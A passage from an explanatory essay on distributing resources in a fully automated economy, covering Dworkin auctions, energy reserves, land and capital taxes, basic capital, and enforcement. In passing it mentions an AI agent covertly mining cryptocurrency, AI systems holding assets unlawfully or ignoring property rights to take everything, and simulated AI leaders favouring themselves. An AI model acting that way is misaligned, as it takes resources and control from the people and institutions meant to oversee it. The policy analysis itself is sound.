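For such a market, Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of agent currency, and their agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power and access to data. For example, two people might each have 100 credits to bid for a shared supply of 100 units of energy and 100 hours of computing. If one spends 80 credits on energy and 20 on computing, and the other does the opposite, each gets 80% of the resource they want more and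 20% of the other. This division passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, because neither person would prefer the other's share.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or make better use of what it wins, and that people without agents could be left out. It also matters who counts as a user, because if every agent received an equal budget, three people competing with 97 copies of one machine would get only 3% of the credits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that some allocations require proof that a unique human controls the agent, perhaps through an iris scan or other people vouching for them. The credits would also have to be kept separate from ordinary money, since a machine with $900 could otherwise buy other users' credits.

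### Who would enforce the rules

If machines ran the tax office, they could end a subsistence income by not paying it. Access to a reserve of energy depends on whoever operates the grid, and a share certificate is worth little if no court will make a company pay dividends. Tomašev and colleagues say that fast automated markets would need AI "oversight agents", but that these agents would not be effective without broader institutions to support them.

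Simple physical guarantees have the advantage of being easy for people to check. A household with a meter can see whether it has received its guaranteed 10 units of energy, while hardly anyone could tell whether the authorities had correctly assessed a 4% tax on all AI capital. However, people who notice a violation still need some way to make the machines correct it.

Trammell and Ho point out that developed countries already support many people whose work the market doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. They argue that such support could last indefinitely if the rich kept cooperating to punish anyone who stopped contributing. The example is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about a state that needed nobody's work, because these countries still depend on workers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves.

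The timing of reform may therefore matter a great deal. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, says that past innovations such as income tax and value added tax responded to major economic shifts, and sometimes came late. Delay would be riskier in a fully automated economy, because people might by then have lost the influence they needed to secure reform.

### Whether competing states would keep the rules

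Because investors can move capital to countries with lower taxes, Growiec and colleagues expect international coordination to make both basic income and basic capital work better. One proposal they describe would base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales, so that a company couldn't avoid paying by moving its data centres. The proposal would work less well if most customers were machines, because they could move too.

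Shares have an advantage over taxes because, as Trammell and Ho note, the owner receives dividends wherever the company moves. Countries with no large AI companies would benefit little from shares unless they could afford to buy them abroad. Growiec and colleagues cite an argument that full automation would require a globally administered basic income. That would be the fairest option for poorer countries, but it would need more cooperation than governments have usually managed.

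Land can't be moved, so a land tax should survive competition between governments better than a tax on computers. An energy reserve might too. In the example, the reserve raises the price the machine pays from 10 to about 14 per unit, so the machine may go elsewhere. If it leaves, the 100 units of energy remain, and the three people get 66, 20.5 and 13.5 units. They lose anything the machine produced for them or paid in tax. A government might still give up the reserve if it feared falling behind a military rival that let machines use all its energy.

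### What happens when machines own property

Growiec and colleagues distinguish an economy in which people own the AI companies from one in which people and autonomous AI systems each accumulate capital. In the worst case they consider, AI systems ignore human property rights and take everything, which makes ordinary redistribution irrelevant. AI systems might also hold some assets unlawfully while people still control most institutions.

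| Policy | Machines own nothing | Machines own some assets | Machines hold some assets unlawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Works if owners consume | Misses what machines use | Misses what machines use |
| Capital tax | Works if owners can't move or hide capital | Works if the state can make machines pay | Works only on assets the state can find |
| Land or energy tax | Works | Works | Works where the state can record and charge for use |
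| Energy reserve | Works | Works | Works if people control the grid |
| Shares for everyone | Works if companies pay dividends | Covers only human-owned companies | Covers only human-owned companies |

Universal basic capital becomes much less reliable once machines own assets. If the machines' part of the economy grows faster than the rest, people will have equal shares of a shrinking part of the total. This might look like progress in ordinary statistics. Growiec and colleagues find that inequality among people could fall as autonomous AI takes more of the income, because there would be less capital income to divide unequally among them. To detect the problem, a government would have to measure how much people as a whole received.

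An energy tax can reach some machines that a capital tax would miss. When an AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency, as ROME did, whoever runs the computers pays for the electricity and has a reason to investigate a high bill. The tax wouldn't reach a machine that had built its own power station on a remote site, and only an inspection would reveal that machine.

### Markets, public allocation and mixed systems

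The argument for markets is that no single office could keep track of what millions of people and agents want, whereas prices can combine this information and change quickly. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a study of traffic control in which a planner that directly controlled most vehicles could not both serve each user's interests and withstand competition. Decentralised competition gave the best overall result. This is only one case, and it offers little evidence about bidders with very unequal budgets. A bid reflects wealth as well as need, so the machine with 900 might use its last unit of energy to check once more that a car is red when the poorest person needs that unit to keep warm.

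A public authority could put the person first, as in Texas, where the law provides for disconnecting some large electricity users in a shortage. Machines capable of running an economy might also help governments plan better than they have in the past. In the most extreme version, everyone would own an equal share of all capital, which Growiec and colleagues call "fully automated luxury communism", after a book by Aaron Bastani. But whoever controls the allocation can favour themselves. In the small simulated worlds of AI agents, elected leaders gave themselves more of the work. If machines or a few people gained control of such an authority, everyone else would have no property of their own to rely on.

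A mixed system would guarantee people a basic amount of energy, land and income and let the market allocate the rest. It seems the most promising of these arrangements, because people couldn't be outbid for the basics and officials wouldn't have to decide every use. But the guarantee would always have rich opponents. In the energy example, abolishing the reserve would give the machine another 27 units, worth about 386 at the market price. The three people together have only 100 to spend on defending the reserve, so they would need protection that money can't easily overturn, such as a constitutional right backed by control of the power lines.
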